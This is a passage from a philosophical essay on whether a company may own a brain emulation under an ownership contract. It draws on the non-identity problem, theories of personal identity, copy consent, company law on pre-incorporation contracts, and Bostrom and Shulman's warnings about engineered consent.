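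Each model fits Ines in some way. She earns more than she costs, as an employee usually does. Like a child, she depends on someone else to stay alive. The company could stop her, restore her to her state last Tuesday or alter her, as the operator of the simulated world could.

Even the employer model excludes Contract A, because employees can quit. The god model imposes the heaviest obligations, yet it is the easiest to reconcile with ownership. Many religious people believe they belong to God and don't feel wronged by it. According to Jorati, Leibniz thought God could be the master of free beings, presumably because he governs them for their own happiness. A company that looked after Ines well enough might claim that it, too, governs her for her own happiness.

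A duty of care doesn't by itself rule out owning the one who receives the care. People own dogs and owe them food and shelter. Leibniz treated ownership and care as separate matters. He argued that rational souls are "naturally and inalienably free", so no human being can fully own another. He also argued that even if someone could, the owner would have to treat the slave fairly and promote the slave's happiness and virtue.

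Schwitzgebel and Garza also need more than a duty of care to rule out ownership. Their main argument provides this by holding that a created mind deserves similar moral consideration to a human being if there is no morally relevant difference between them. They say that treating such a mind as having lower standing because the law calls it property is about as odious as human slavery. This equal standing protects Ines from a kind owner as well as a cruel one, and would protect her even if nobody had created her.

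### The conditions a creator may set

Parents constantly set conditions, and many are good for the child. Pufendorf let a father keep what a young son earned, since the father paid for the son's food and education. So a creator's duty doesn't forbid every condition. Schwitzgebel and Garza's standard of a fair chance at a satisfactory life suggests a way to judge each term of Contract A.

The company could probably decide what work Ines does for a few years, as employers do. It could probably also recover its costs with interest, as under Contract B, because she would still keep some of her earnings and would eventually be free. People who prefer the parent model may dislike even this cost recovery, since a fertility clinic bills the parents and the child never owes the money. But adults often pay for their own medical treatment, and Contract B is more like that if Ines arranged her scan herself.

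Taking all of Ines's earnings for ever is harder to defend. In *Debatable AI Persons*, Schwitzgebel considers giving some rights but not others to artificial minds that might or might not be persons. He warns that someone with no property in a society based on property depends completely on other people's willingness to support her, which in practice might become slavery. Under Contract A, Ines saves nothing, so even if the company let her leave, she could not pay for her first month on somebody else's hardware.

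A company also couldn't reconcile its duty with a power to stop her whenever it likes, the same power Ana and Vijay claimed over their son. The ban on leaving is at least as bad, because the company can't send her out with a fair chance and also forbid her to go. These two terms make Contract A ownership rather than a harsh loan or a bad job.

Pufendorf thinks that a father who can't feed his child may sell him into a tolerable slavery rather than let him starve. But the sale must be open to reconsideration if the father's fortunes improve or a relative offers to ransom the child. So even a writer who accepted slavery wanted a way out for someone sold to save his life. Contract A provides none, so if Ines's sister offered the company its 1,200 and a handsome profit, it could refuse.

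### A mind that is grown up from the start

Schwitzgebel and Garza concede that the parent model fits less well if a created mind has mature judgment from birth. Ines is an adult accountant from her first moment and can understand contracts better than many people who write them. The company could say that because she doesn't need a parent, it owes her nothing special.

But parents have authority over their children because children can't yet look after themselves. Pufendorf says nature gives a father as much power as he needs to bring them up until they can manage on their own. If Ines needs no bringing up, the company has neither a parent's duties nor a parent's authority. She is like a grown child who has left home, and owes the company at most respect and gratitude.

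She still needs hardware, but she can pay for it, so a company that starts her takes on much less than Ana and Vijay did. It may have to host her at cost for a while and let her take her file elsewhere, but it doesn't have to support her for eighteen years. Creators' duties are therefore less likely to stop anyone from starting minds like hers. An emulation of a small child, or of someone with advanced dementia, could not support itself, and whoever started it would have duties much closer to a parent's.

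An adult can also release other people from their duties to her. Suppose Ines states in writing before her scan that she wants no special care from whoever runs her emulation. The company that runs it then has one fewer obligation to her, but it doesn't gain a right to her earnings or a right to keep her from leaving. To claim those rights, it would have to show that a person can sell herself, which Mill and Ellerman deny for reasons that don't depend on how she came to exist.

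Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, advise creators to avoid anything that would be heinous according to any reasonable moral theory with substantial support among informed people. They note that some utilitarian theories might permit someone to create rational minds and then enslave and kill them for pleasure, as long as happiness outweighed suffering overall. They think creators should not do this, since theories based on individual rights condemn it. Part of their reason is that creating such minds is optional, and nothing very terrible is likely to happen if people refrain.

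That advice seems right for a mind that somebody would have to design from scratch, because no particular person is waiting to exist. It is less obviously right for a dying woman who hopes that someone will run her scan. A company willing to offer her a loan or an ordinary job can follow the advice without making her worse off, but if ownership is the only offer, following it would leave her in storage.

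## Whether someone can be wronged by terms their existence depends on

If Ines complains about Contract A, the company can reply that it would not have started her on other terms and that, as she admits, her life is worth living. Parents could say much the same to a child whose life is hard but good on balance. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, the puzzle of how an act can wrong someone who would not have existed without it and whose life is worth living.

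### Three beliefs that conflict

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, the puzzle arises from three beliefs that are each plausible but seem unable to all be true.

1. An act is wrong only if it makes things worse for someone who exists or will exist.
2. Giving someone a life worth living doesn't make things worse for her if she could never have had a better one.
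3. Some acts that give people such lives are wrong.

Lives like these are more common than they sound. Everyone grows from one egg and one sperm out of hundreds of millions, so if a couple had conceived an hour later, they would almost certainly have had a different child. In *Persons in Prospect*, the philosopher David Velleman describes people in the twenty-second century who walk to work and read by candlelight because we wasted fuel. If we had turned our heating down, different couples would have conceived at different moments, and those people would never have existed.

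Kavka (1982), in *The Paradox of Future Individuals*, credits Robert Adams, Derek Parfit and Thomas Schwartz with discovering the argument independently. His best-known case is the closest to Ines's. A couple who want no child sign a binding contract with a rich man, who will pay them $50,000 to conceive one and hand it over at birth as his slave. They will have no way to free the child later. The boy's life is hard but worth living. Kavka calls the couple's act outrageous. Yet if they had turned the money down, they would have had no child. Even if they had then decided to have one, Kavka thought it "enormously improbable" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) that they could have produced the same boy.

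One response is to drop the requirement that a wrong act be worse for someone, and to judge acts by how much good they produce. That can explain why a fourteen-year-old should wait ten years and have a different, happier child, but not why Kavka's couple acted wrongly, since their alternative was no child. Hurley and Weinberg (2015) point out in *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?* that the slave child's life may be worth living and may even modestly benefit other people. By the same reasoning, running Ines under Contract A is better than leaving her in storage. Even when an act is wrong on this view, the view doesn't explain why the child himself has a complaint.

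### Making someone in order to use them

Kant held that we must never treat people merely as means to our own ends. Kavka revised the rule so that it also forbids treating the creation of a rational being merely as a means. In his example, a couple conceive a boy to be a slave, and they do it only for the $50,000 they are paid. They break the revised rule even though the boy is better off alive.

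According to Rendall (2011), in *Non-identity, Sufficiency and Exploitation*, Parfit objected that Kavka's rule doesn't explain what is wrong with using up resources or burying nuclear waste. People who do these things may ruin their descendants' lives, but they aren't using their descendants for anything. The objection shows that the rule isn't a complete solution, but it doesn't help the company, which plainly intends to use Ines.

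The company has a better defence because of the word "only". Plenty of farmers have had children partly because they needed help on the farm, and nobody thinks they enslaved those children. The company can say that it checked that Ines would find her life worth living, and that it asked her, which the couple couldn't do. Hurley and Weinberg accept that a capable adult's agreement usually shows that she isn't a mere means. But they think it fails to show this when people are very vulnerable, usually because of harsh circumstances. So the couple fairly clearly break Kavka's rule, while whether the company breaks it depends on how good Ines's consent is.

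Kavka had two other complaints about the couple. He thought that everyone should have at least a minimally decent life and be able to take part in the main activities of human and community living, and that the slave boy's life falls below this standard. Ines's life might not, since she has work she is good at and perhaps friends. But she can't save, move or resign, and people will disagree about whether a life without those freedoms can meet the standard.

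His remaining complaint is that the couple use their unearned control over whether the boy lives to "extort" his freedom from him. Kavka compares them to someone who finds water in a drought and sells it at an outrageous price. The boy might have accepted their terms if he could somehow have bargained with them before his conception, but Kavka says that agreeing in such coercive circumstances would not make the bargain fair.

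Rendall builds his own theory on this complaint. He notes that exploiters commonly offer gains only to people who make concessions. Those who accept are better off, but their group gets less than its share. We often deal with this by making a right impossible to give up, and Rendall thinks we should do the same for future people. His reasoning fits emulations fairly well. If a company can choose which of a thousand saved states to run, each one that waives its right to leave gains a life, but the company soon requires the waiver from any state it runs. The weakness is that one of the thousand might reasonably prefer to be allowed to waive the right and be run.

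### Rights that survive a benefit

James Woodward answered Parfit in 1986 by separating people's rights from their interest in being as well off as possible. In his example, an airline refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race, and the plane crashes, killing everyone aboard. The refusal saved his life but still violated his right not to face racial discrimination. If everyone has a right not to be born a slave, then Kavka's couple violate the boy's right, even though he would not otherwise have existed.

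The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an objection in which two slaves with no hope of escape have a child, who will certainly be a slave too. If having a child who will be enslaved violates the child's right, these parents seem to wrong him, which is hard to believe. A defender of Woodward can answer that the enslavers, not the parents, wrong the child. That answer doesn't weaken Ines's case, because the company that starts her would also own her.

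Parfit's own objection was that people can waive their rights, and that we may treat someone who is glad to exist as having waived his. When a surgeon amputates an unconscious patient's arm to save her life, we don't say he violated her rights, because we can safely assume that she would have agreed. Parfit thinks we can assume the same about anyone whose life is worth living. The slave boy will regret his slavery, but he won't regret his parents' decision, since without it he would never have existed.

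Woodward replied that the surgeon never violated a right, though he didn't explain why the airline did. Hurley and Weinberg explain the difference by saying that the surgeon acts for the patient, out of respect for her, whereas the airline discounts a claim the passenger has on it. They add cases in which a person would have agreed, or is pleased afterwards, and has still been wronged. I may not redecorate your living room while you are climbing in the Himalayas and out of reach, even to your taste. A plastic surgeon who operates on a sleeping woman without her consent wrongs her even if she likes her new nose.

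Hurley and Weinberg distinguish two things that Parfit might mean by a waiver. He might mean that the boy, given a choice between slavery and never existing, would choose slavery. They reply that a choice between a damaged life and no life is too dire to make wrongful treatment rightful. Or he might mean only that the boy is glad to be alive. In that case, they say, the boy has answered whether he is better off, not whether his parents treated him properly. Parfit himself allows something similar when he says that a teenager's child can be glad that she had him and still judge that she should have waited. Velleman agrees that being glad to be born doesn't waive a person's birthright.

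Hurley and Weinberg still need to say which claims the unborn have on us. They leave open what standard of care creators owe, though they suggest it should depend on the creator's motives and on whether she could easily have done better. The plastic surgeon example won't persuade someone who doubts that the boy ever had a claim against being conceived into slavery, because everyone already agrees that a sleeping woman has a right to her nose.

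### Whether signing is the waiver

Parfit has to guess what the slave boy would have agreed to, but the company can ask Ines. If a person can waive this kind of complaint, her signature on a contract she has read is much better evidence of a waiver than her being glad to exist would be. So if we accept Parfit's reply, she seems to have given up any complaint about the company's decision to start her.

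She has a different complaint if the company later refuses to let her go, because the non-identity problem, where it is a problem at all, protects only those who bring someone into existence, not those who hold that person afterwards. In Kavka's case, the couple can say that they had no way to give this boy a better life. But the rich man who bought him could free him on his tenth birthday, and the boy would go on existing. If the man keeps him, he makes the boy worse off than he would otherwise be.

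Under Contract A, the company is both the couple and the buyer. In the fifth year, nothing the company decides can change the fact that Ines has existed, so it could release her without undoing any of her life. Her gladness at having been started has no bearing on that decision. So if her signature waives her complaint about being held, it must do so as a promise about the future. That promise is open to Mill's objection to promises never to choose again, and the company can't use the non-identity problem to answer that objection.

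The company can reply that the two decisions can't be separated, since it would not have started her without the power to keep her. That may be true, but the rich man could also say that he would never have paid $50,000 for a child he had to free at ten. This explains why he wanted the power to keep the child past ten, and perhaps why the couple got their money, but it doesn't show that he has a right to use that power.

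### Burdens without consent

Seana Shiffrin argues that an act can harm someone even if it leaves them better off overall. She imagines a rich man who drops gold bars from a plane as gifts to the people below, whom he can't ask first. One bar breaks a man's arm. He keeps the gold and may think himself lucky overall, but Shiffrin says the donor harmed him and owes him something for the arm. A surgeon who breaks a patient's ribs to restart her heart is different, because he is saving her from something worse. Shiffrin thinks we may sometimes harm people without their consent to spare them a greater harm, but not to give them a benefit they didn't need.

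She thinks creating a person is like dropping the gold. A person who doesn't exist is in no danger, so parents don't rescue a child from anything by creating her, whatever good they give her. They also impose serious burdens on the child without asking. Parents may therefore owe their child something for those burdens, even if the child is glad to be alive.

Most people object that this makes nearly every parent a wrongdoer, because all children will get ill, grieve and die. Shiffrin partly agrees, since she doesn't regard having children as entirely innocent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if we don't compare bad conditions with any alternative, it is hard to say which ones count as harms. But Shiffrin's view doesn't rest only on a list of harmful conditions. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she also argues that the descendants of American slaves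 can claim reparations even though slavery was a condition of their birth. She thinks the opposing argument relies on a "caricature" of harm borrowed from economics, and that slavery crosses boundaries of respect whether or not it leaves anyone worse off overall.

Shiffrin's gold bar case supports Ines's complaint less if she signed before the scan, because the lack of consent is a large part of what the donor did wrong. Someone who shouts up to the plane that he will risk a broken arm has little to complain about when the gold hits him. The case much more strongly supports the complaint of a mind that the company wakes before asking for its agreement. If running Ines saves her from death, the company is more like the surgeon than the man in the plane.

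Rahul Kumar avoids the word "harm" and draws on Thomas Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject every principle allowing it. On Kumar's view, people may legitimately expect certain things from those who have power over their interests, and someone who culpably ignores these expectations wrongs them even if they end up no worse off. His main example is parents who don't bother with an available genetic test. He thinks they wrong their child by taking a risk with her life that wasn't theirs to take, even if she turns out to be healthy.

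Hurley and Weinberg object that the risk was not avoidable for that child, since parents who heeded the test would have had a different child. Kumar has since suggested that we should consider what people in a certain position typically have reason to want, without asking which person will occupy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason to doubt that this settles the matter. People in general have reason not to want the side effects of a fertility treatment, but it isn't clear that the treatment wrongs someone who could not have existed without it.

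This objection has much less force for Ines, because the company could have started her without owning her. Kumar's question is whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that lets operators own every mind that agrees to be owned. Minds who depend on operators have an obvious reason to reject it if a loan would work instead. Operators would have to answer that a loan costs them too much. Ines's signature may lower the pay she can expect, as signing a contract can in any job. It is harder to see how it could cancel the expectation that she will go on governing her own life, because Kumar thinks people deserve respect because they can do that.

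### Accepting that nobody is wronged

David Boonin gives up the belief that these acts are wrong. He thinks the couple act permissibly if the slave boy's life is worth living and nobody else suffers. In his view, we recoil because when one person's actions cause another's life to go badly, they have nearly always made it worse than it would have been. Non-identity cases are a rare exception that we find hard to keep in mind, so we blame the couple as if they had taken a free child and sold him.

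The usual answer is that philosophers have known about the exception for about forty years, and many still think the couple did wrong. Boonin's view also seems to excuse too much. Almost any large policy changes who is born, so his view would excuse people who leave a ruined world to their distant descendants, as long as life there is barely worth living.

A follower of Boonin can still condemn some of these acts because of their effects on other people. David Heyd, who also denies that such acts wrong the people they create, gives the example of someone who buries broken glass in a wood before conceiving a child. The glass may cut the neighbour's child too, and that child would have existed anyway. Contract A could have similar effects. If companies can easily get minds that will accept ownership, an emulation who is already running and looking for a new operator will get worse offers.

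If Boonin is right, the company would not wrong Ines by starting her under Contract A even if she had never signed anything. Her consent would then not help justify the start, so the company could stop trying to prove that she gave it freely. But Boonin's argument does not cover the rich man with the ten-year-old slave, or the company once it has started Ines.

Heyd accepts the same result for a different reason from Boonin's, and his reason damages the company's case elsewhere. He thinks it makes no sense to compare how well off someone is with how well off she would have been if she had never existed, because then there would be nobody to be well or badly off. Parfit's argument can survive this, because he only needs to say that existing was not worse for the child. But the company needs the stronger claim that Contract A makes both sides better off, which supporters of the non-worseness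 claim also assume. If Heyd is right and Ines would otherwise never have existed, then the company has gained from the deal, but it makes no sense to say either that she has gained or that she hasn't.

### The same file under another contract

Kavka's couple could not realistically have had the same boy on better terms, but the company could have started the same Ines on better ones. Her saved state is already complete, so the company can load it under Contract A or Contract B, and the woman who wakes starts out the same either way. Her existence depends on the terms only because the company refuses to run her on any others.

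It isn't enough for the company to answer that this refusal is real, and that under Contract B it would have left her in storage. Melinda Roberts explains why. Suppose I shoot you in the arm, but would otherwise have shot you in the heart. You are better off than you would have been, yet I have obviously harmed you, because I could have done nothing. Roberts concludes that we should compare what someone did to a person with the best he could have done for that same person, whatever he would have done instead.

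She uses this to argue that even Kavka's couple harm the boy. No law of nature stopped them from refusing the contract and conceiving at exactly the same moment anyway. Before they acted, the chance of conceiving this particular boy was the same with or without the contract, say one in 200 million. M. Greene objects that on these figures the couple deprived the boy of only a one in 200 million chance of a free life, a loss too small to make their act wrong.

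Greene's objection doesn't apply to Ines, because the company doesn't need luck to produce her. It gets her whichever contract it chooses. On the figures for the two contracts, if it chooses A, she loses 3,300 over ten years and the right to leave after five. Roberts also considers a man who exists because his great-grandparents suffered in the Holocaust, and who wonders whether he must be grateful to their persecutors. She says he need not be, because other causes could equally have led to his existence. Ines may likewise be grateful that somebody started her without being grateful for Contract A.

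Roberts's test proves less than Ines might hope. The company could also have run her for free, so by the same test it makes her worse off by offering B. But a friend who lends me £50 when he could have given it to me hasn't wronged me. The gunman example is also different, because nobody is entitled to shoot me in the heart, whereas the company may be entitled to leave Ines in storage. Roberts does establish that Ines has an alternative to compare Contract A with, so the company can't dismiss her complaint as a confusion about existence. Whether the company owed her that alternative is the same kind of question we ask about any monopolist with a desperate customer.

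Heyd would reject the complaint at an earlier step. Some of his writing suggests that we cannot harm a person whose existence we control, even if we could have given that same person a better life. He says we may decline to give someone any moral status until we produce them. This would apply to Ines, at least if an emulation is a new person.

In a variant of Kavka's 1982 case, the couple have one frozen embryo at a clinic. They can have it implanted and either keep the child or sell him to the rich man. He will be the same child either way. If they sell him, he can truthfully say that his parents could have had him and kept him, and their only defence is that they didn't want him without the money. Few people would accept that he has lost nothing because his parents were greedy. A saved state is like the embryo in that the same mind could be run whether or not it is owned, and it is more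 fully formed.

The company might try to bring back the non-identity problem by arguing that the Ines who works under Contract A couldn't have had Contract B. Under B, it would have started Ines a month later on a cheaper machine, creating a different instance and so a different person. But by that reasoning, a new person would replace her each time the company moved her to a new server. The company can hardly believe this, because it expects the person on the new server to honour what the person on the old one agreed to.

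### Reviving Ines or making someone new

Whether the woman who wakes is Ines or somebody new with Ines's memories has made little difference so far, but it matters a great deal to what the company may do before it starts her.

| | The emulation is Ines | The emulation is a new person |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the file is like | Reviving someone from a coma | Having a child |
| Leaving it in storage is like | Refusing a rescue | Not having a child |
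| What she gets from being started | More of a life she already had | A first life, if existence can be a benefit |
| Who signed before the scan | She did | A woman who has since died |

Suppose a hospital can revive a woman from a coma for 1,200 and knows that she will repay it out of her wages. If it leaves her in the coma, people will expect a good reason, such as having only one machine and a sicker patient, or being unable to wait for the money. Her refusal to belong to the hospital would not be a good reason. If Ines is in the same position, the company can't take for granted that it may leave her in storage, and much of the case for Contract A starts from that assumption.

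A couple who decide against having a child don't need an excuse. If the emulation would be a new person, the company is in the same position and may choose never to run the file. That might go against the wishes of the woman who died, but it wouldn't be abandoning anyone.

The company wants to treat the emulation as Ines when it relies on the contract she signed before the scan, and as a new person when it explains why it may refuse to run her, but it can't consistently do both. If the emulation is Ines, the signature is hers, and refusing to run her is refusing to rescue her. If she is a new person, she hasn't signed anything.

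The company has two ways around this. It can wake her and get a fresh signature, which is hers whether or not she is Ines, but by then refusing means being stopped. Or it can hold that she is Ines and that nobody has a duty to revive the dead at their own expense. The second position is consistent, and many people would find it natural, since we don't usually think strangers must pay for one another's second lives. It is weaker when reviving her costs the company nothing in the end.

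In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers sets out the arguments about whether an emulation is the same person as the original. In one case, a machine copies the brain of a man called Dave without damaging it, and an emulation wakes up while Dave is still sitting in his chair. It seems clear that the emulation is not Dave. But the emulation would be exactly the same if the scan had destroyed his brain. It is odd to think that killing Dave would turn the copy into him, so the emulation seems to be a new person in that case too.

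In another case, surgeons replace one per cent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. Dave keeps talking and thinking throughout. There is no month in which it seems right to say he has died, so after a hundred months the fully artificial Dave still seems to be Dave. The surgeons could also do the work in a hundred days, or a hundred minutes. If he survives those procedures, it is hard to see why he wouldn't survive a scan that does everything at once.

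Both arguments look sound, but at least one must be wrong. Chalmers is reasonably confident that Dave would survive the gradual replacement, but much less sure that someone would survive sudden destruction and copying, which is what happened to Ines. Those who think a person is a living human animal will say that Ines died in the clinic, while those who think a person continues wherever her memories and character do, with the right sort of causal connection, will say that she has been unconscious.

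Nozick proposed a compromise, which Chalmers also discusses. A later person is you if she continues you closely enough and nobody else does so equally well. Under this theory, Dave is still Dave if the scan leaves him undamaged, and the emulation is Dave if the scan destroys the original. If the company starts one instance of Ines's saved file, it revives her. If it starts two at the same moment, neither continues her better than the other, so neither is Ines and the company has made two new people. The theory therefore has the awkward result that the company could escape whatever it owes Ines by starting two instances at once.

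Parfit thought cases like this show that we care about the wrong thing. If a dying woman knew that two people would wake with her memories, plans and affections, he thought she should regard that as about as good as ordinary survival, even though she can't be identical to both. On his view, whether the emulation is "really" Ines may have no deep answer, but Ines could still have nearly everything that makes people want to live longer. Never running the emulation would then be bad in much the way that refusing a rescue is bad, and the contract Ines signed would have nearly as much authority over the emulation as its own past promises.

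The woman's signature doesn't save the company's argument. The more closely the emulation continues her, the more weight her signature carries, but the less freedom the company has to leave the file unrun.

It may also matter that a saved state can be run later. A drowning man must be helped now or not at all, but Ines's file will be as good in ten years as it is today. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman rely on a similar thought in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022) when they recommend storing enough information about the most advanced AI systems to reconstruct them later, so that people could revive them and improve their existence. A company that keeps the file safe and lets others run it has postponed a rescue or left it to someone else. The company would make its refusal final by deleting the file or by permanently keeping it where no one else can run it. Even a delay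 can harm Ines, since her sister will be ten years older and her friends may have died.

None of this applies to a copy that a running emulation makes of herself. The original still exists, so making the copy rescues nobody, and declining to make it resembles declining to have a child on almost any view of identity. The operator therefore has the most freedom in this case. But once the copy is awake, she is a separate person from the original who agreed on her behalf, and she could have been started on better terms.

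## Whose consent it is, and what a yes shows

Suppose Ines got Contract B after all, has repaid the loan, and now rents her own hardware. The company asks her permission to make a copy, who will work under Contract A, and offers Ines 1,000 for her signature. It can afford this, since on the earlier figures it would still be 2,600 ahead after ten years. Ines signs, and the company copies her a minute later. The copy, Ines Two, wakes up remembering that she has just said yes.

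### A promise that both of them remember

The case for holding Ines Two to the contract starts from that memory. She read every clause, and her opinion of it is the same as it was a minute ago. A man who took out a mortgage at thirty still has to pay it at fifty, even if his job and opinions have changed, and Ines Two has changed much less than he has. In the 2023 version of *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman note that we hold people responsible for what their earlier selves did, and that instances of one mind could be more closely related than distant stages of a human life. They suggest that such instances may share rights and responsibilities.

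Commenters on Hanson's Overcoming Bias post "On Disowning Descendants" argued about this. One defender of copying wrote that we know pretty well what an em would want, because it is a copy of someone who consented "just moments prior". A critic answered that the original had agreed to be copied but had not agreed to be the copy. The defender replied that the original had agreed to both. Otherwise, he said, someone might as well kill him in his sleep tonight, since tomorrow's self hasn't consented to waking up. The critic then imagined an original "chilling on a luxurious island paradise" who sends his copy into a slavery he would never accept for himself.

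The two were partly talking about different things. The defender assumed that ems would own themselves and could shut themselves down painlessly whenever they liked, so even he wasn't claiming that an original can sign a copy into Contract A.

The island example does show what is wrong with the comparison to a mortgage. The man who took out a mortgage at thirty knew he would be the one paying at fifty, so he had a reason to haggle over the interest. Ines has no such reason, because she keeps the 1,000 and her freedom. Her yes is good evidence of how Ines Two understands the clauses, but poor evidence of whether Ines Two would accept living under them. The one important thing Ines Two has learned since is that she will be the one living under them.

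If two friends agree that whoever loses a coin toss will wash up, the loser can't complain that she agreed before she knew the result, because she took the risk of losing. But she could complain if the other friend had known all along that he would win. This suggests a test of Ines's consent. The two instances are identical at the moment of copying, so the company could toss a coin afterwards to decide which goes free. If Ines would sign on those terms, she has risked everything that Ines Two stands to lose. If she would sign only when she was certain of staying free, she is volunteering somebody else. Hanson's ems, who must be ready to take on any of the roles, pass this test, but an Ines who sells her signature for 1,000 probably wouldn't.

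Even if Ines passes, Ines Two is only in the position of someone who signed for her own future, and all the objections to selling oneself still apply.

Shared responsibility also helps the company less than it might hope. Bostrom and Shulman's examples are intellectual property and reputation, which instances could share without any of them serving anybody. If Ines and Ines Two share responsibility for the contract, the company could demand half of the work from Ines, or all of it if Ines Two refused. If Ines would be appalled to hear this, she never thought of the promise as her own.

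The defender in the thread also pointed out that children never consent to being born, and that making a helpless child imposes far more than copying a willing adult does. The critic replied that society makes parents look after their children or hand them over to someone who will. Both points seem right, and together they favour Ines Two. Parents may have a child without its consent, but they can't sign it up to a lifelong contract. So Ines's yes might permit the company to start Ines Two and still leave Ines Two free to turn down Contract A when she wakes.

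### Contracts made before a company exists

Courts have long dealt with contracts signed for parties that didn't yet exist. People setting up a business, whom lawyers call promoters, often need premises, stock and staff before they have registered the company that will run it.

*Crossing Time's Boundaries* (Omar, 2005) describes *Kelner v Baxter* (1866), the leading English case on contracts made for a company that does not yet exist. The promoters of a hotel company bought wine on its behalf. The hotel used the wine and the directors tried to ratify the purchase (approve it retrospectively), but the company failed without paying. The court made the promoters pay. Because the company did not exist when they made the deal, its later approval could not transfer the debt to it.

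The result was harsher in *Newborne v Sensolid (Great Britain) Ltd* (1954). Mr Newborne signed a contract to sell ham in the name of a company that did not yet exist. The price fell and the buyer refused delivery. Lord Goddard ruled that "there never was a contract", so Mr Newborne couldn't enforce it himself.

According to the official note to Britain's *Companies Act 2006*, a contract made for a company before its incorporation binds the company only if a new contract on the same terms is made afterwards. The parties can make the new contract expressly, or their behaviour can imply it, but Omar explains that carrying out the old one is not enough. In a 1904 case, a company tried to take up an option on a lease that its promoters had arranged, after test boring showed that the land held coal. The court thought the company's behaviour was too ambiguous to count as a new agreement.

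If the same rules applied to emulations, Ines's signature would not bind Ines Two. Starting work the next morning would not bind her either, though she might well do it, since she remembers agreeing to the work and has accounts to finish. She would have to make her own agreement.

Until then, the person who signed is responsible. Section 51 of the Act (*A company's capacity and related matters*, 2017 text) treats the contract as made with the signer unless the parties agreed otherwise. Omar describes a record company that advanced £6,000 for a pop group called Cheap Mean and Nasty. The promoter signed for a management company that nobody ever formed, the group never played, and the court held him personally liable. On this model, if Ines Two turns down Contract A, the company can ask Ines for its 1,000 back, and perhaps for the cost of making the copy. That would make originals think harder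 before they sign for anyone.

Omar lists Ireland, Malaysia and Singapore among the countries that let a company adopt a contract made before its incorporation without making a new one. William Fry's *Pre-incorporation Contracts* (2016), a law firm's note on the Irish rules, explains that the signer is personally bound, and entitled to the benefit, unless the company ratifies. Ratifying can have lasting effects, as in a Singapore case where promoters offered by letter to make one of their number chairman for life. After incorporation, the company passed a resolution in similar terms. When it later tried to remove him, the court treated the resolution as having ratified the letter.

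Even under these statutes, the company decides whether to ratify. In 1962 Britain's Jenkins Committee proposed letting companies adopt earlier contracts without needing the other side's consent. A similar rule for emulations would let Ines Two hold the operator to a good bargain that Ines had made for her and reject a bad one.

The operator can object that a hotel company remembers nothing, whereas Ines Two remembers signing, so in the wine case she corresponds to the promoter as much as to the hotel. That is fair, but Ines is also the promoter, and she, not Ines Two, has the 1,000.

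The copy is also in a worse position than the hotel. A company that declines a contract goes on existing, but if Ines Two declines, the operator may stop her, and a threat to do that can invalidate a new agreement as easily as an old one. For her to have a real chance to refuse, the operator would have to tell her that she is the copy, let her run for a while before asking, and keep hosting her on ordinary terms if she says no.

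The operator could afford to wait. If Ines Two works for three months while she decides, she earns 120 above her running costs, which can go towards the 1,200 spent on starting her. Company law has rules about timing that she might find useful. Australia gives a company a reasonable time to ratify its promoters' contracts if they set no deadline. The Netherlands presumes mismanagement if a company ratifies such contracts and becomes insolvent within a year of its incorporation. A court could be similarly suspicious of a yes that Ines Two gave in her first hours and regretted within a year.

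If she refuses, she may still owe something. Omar mentions a man who acted for a company without knowing that it no longer existed. The court found no contract but awarded him a reasonable sum for his work. An operator that started Ines Two in good faith could ask for its reasonable costs on the same principle. She might answer that Ines ordered the copy and should pay for it.

### What later approval proves

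Suppose instead that nobody asks Ines Two anything until she has worked under Contract A for five years. The company then asks whether she is glad that it made her, and she says she is.

Being glad to exist doesn't waive a complaint about how one was created or treated, but Ines Two's answer may still count for something. If a man borrows his neighbour's car without asking and she later tells him she doesn't mind, she has forgiven him, and it would be petty of her to bring it up again. But he still took it without permission, and her answer doesn't let him take it again next week. Similarly, Ines Two can drop her complaint about the last five years, but that doesn't mean the company had her consent during them, and it doesn't commit her to a sixth.

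When a company ratifies a contract, Irish and French law treat it as a party from the contract's original date. This legal fiction is useful for a contract to buy wine. If operators could backdate an emulation's consent, they could put her to work first and seek her approval after she had spent years depending on them.

Bostrom and Shulman give approval a limited role, and they say they aren't ready to endorse their propositions with confidence. Most of the propositions about consent refer to AIs, though Bostrom and Shulman also think that sufficiently faithful emulations of human brains would be conscious.

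One proposition is that nobody should use an AI for work without its consent if it is capable of informed consent. By this standard, the company has wronged Ines Two for five years, however she feels about it now. Another is that if AIs can evaluate their own creation, people should design and treat them so that they are likely to approve of it. Treatment matters because a maker who relied on design alone could build minds that would approve of anything. Bostrom and Shulman also advise against making minds that will probably suffer a great deal, even if those minds would be glad to have been made, in particular to guard against "engineered consent to misery".

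The rule about misery is easy to accept for a mind built to put up with anything, but harder to accept for an emulation whose preferences come from an ordinary human life. Plenty of people have been miserable for years for the sake of a cause or a novel, and would say it was worth it. If one of them wanted her emulation to carry on in the same way, refusing to run it would override a judgement that nobody had engineered. The reason Bostrom and Shulman give is weaker in her case. Still, an operator who makes money from her misery is the wrong person to decide whether she really approves of it.

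In *Digital Minds*, Mogensen, Saad and Butlin suggest that creating sophisticated minds that merely serve people might be a kind of moral tragedy, even if those minds consent enthusiastically. But they also say it is hard to explain why it would be wrong to create beings who find authentic happiness in serving as other people's instruments.

It is sometimes easy to explain what is wrong with an emulation's agreement to be owned. If Ines wanted other things until the company adjusted her, the company has taken those things from her. That explanation fails if she has always been happiest working for somebody else, and anyone who still objects has to find fault with the arrangement itself.

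### A million who said yes

Bostrom and Shulman also warn that informed consent does not reliably protect AIs, even those as capable as a human adult. They particularly worry about engineered consent, and about an unusually compliant individual copying itself until there is "an enormous exploited underclass". An operator could use such copying to produce that underclass without altering anyone's mind.

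Suppose an operator starts 1,000 saved minds, explains Contract A to each of them and asks whether they accept. Ten do. The operator stops the other 990, saves the ten just after they agree, and starts 100,000 instances of each. A million emulations now work under Contract A, and all of them remember agreeing to it.

| What the operator counts | Yes | No | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running instances | 1,000,000 | 0 | 100% |
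| Running instances, and each mind that refused | 1,000,000 | 990 | 99.9% |
| Minds that it asked | 10 | 990 | 1% |

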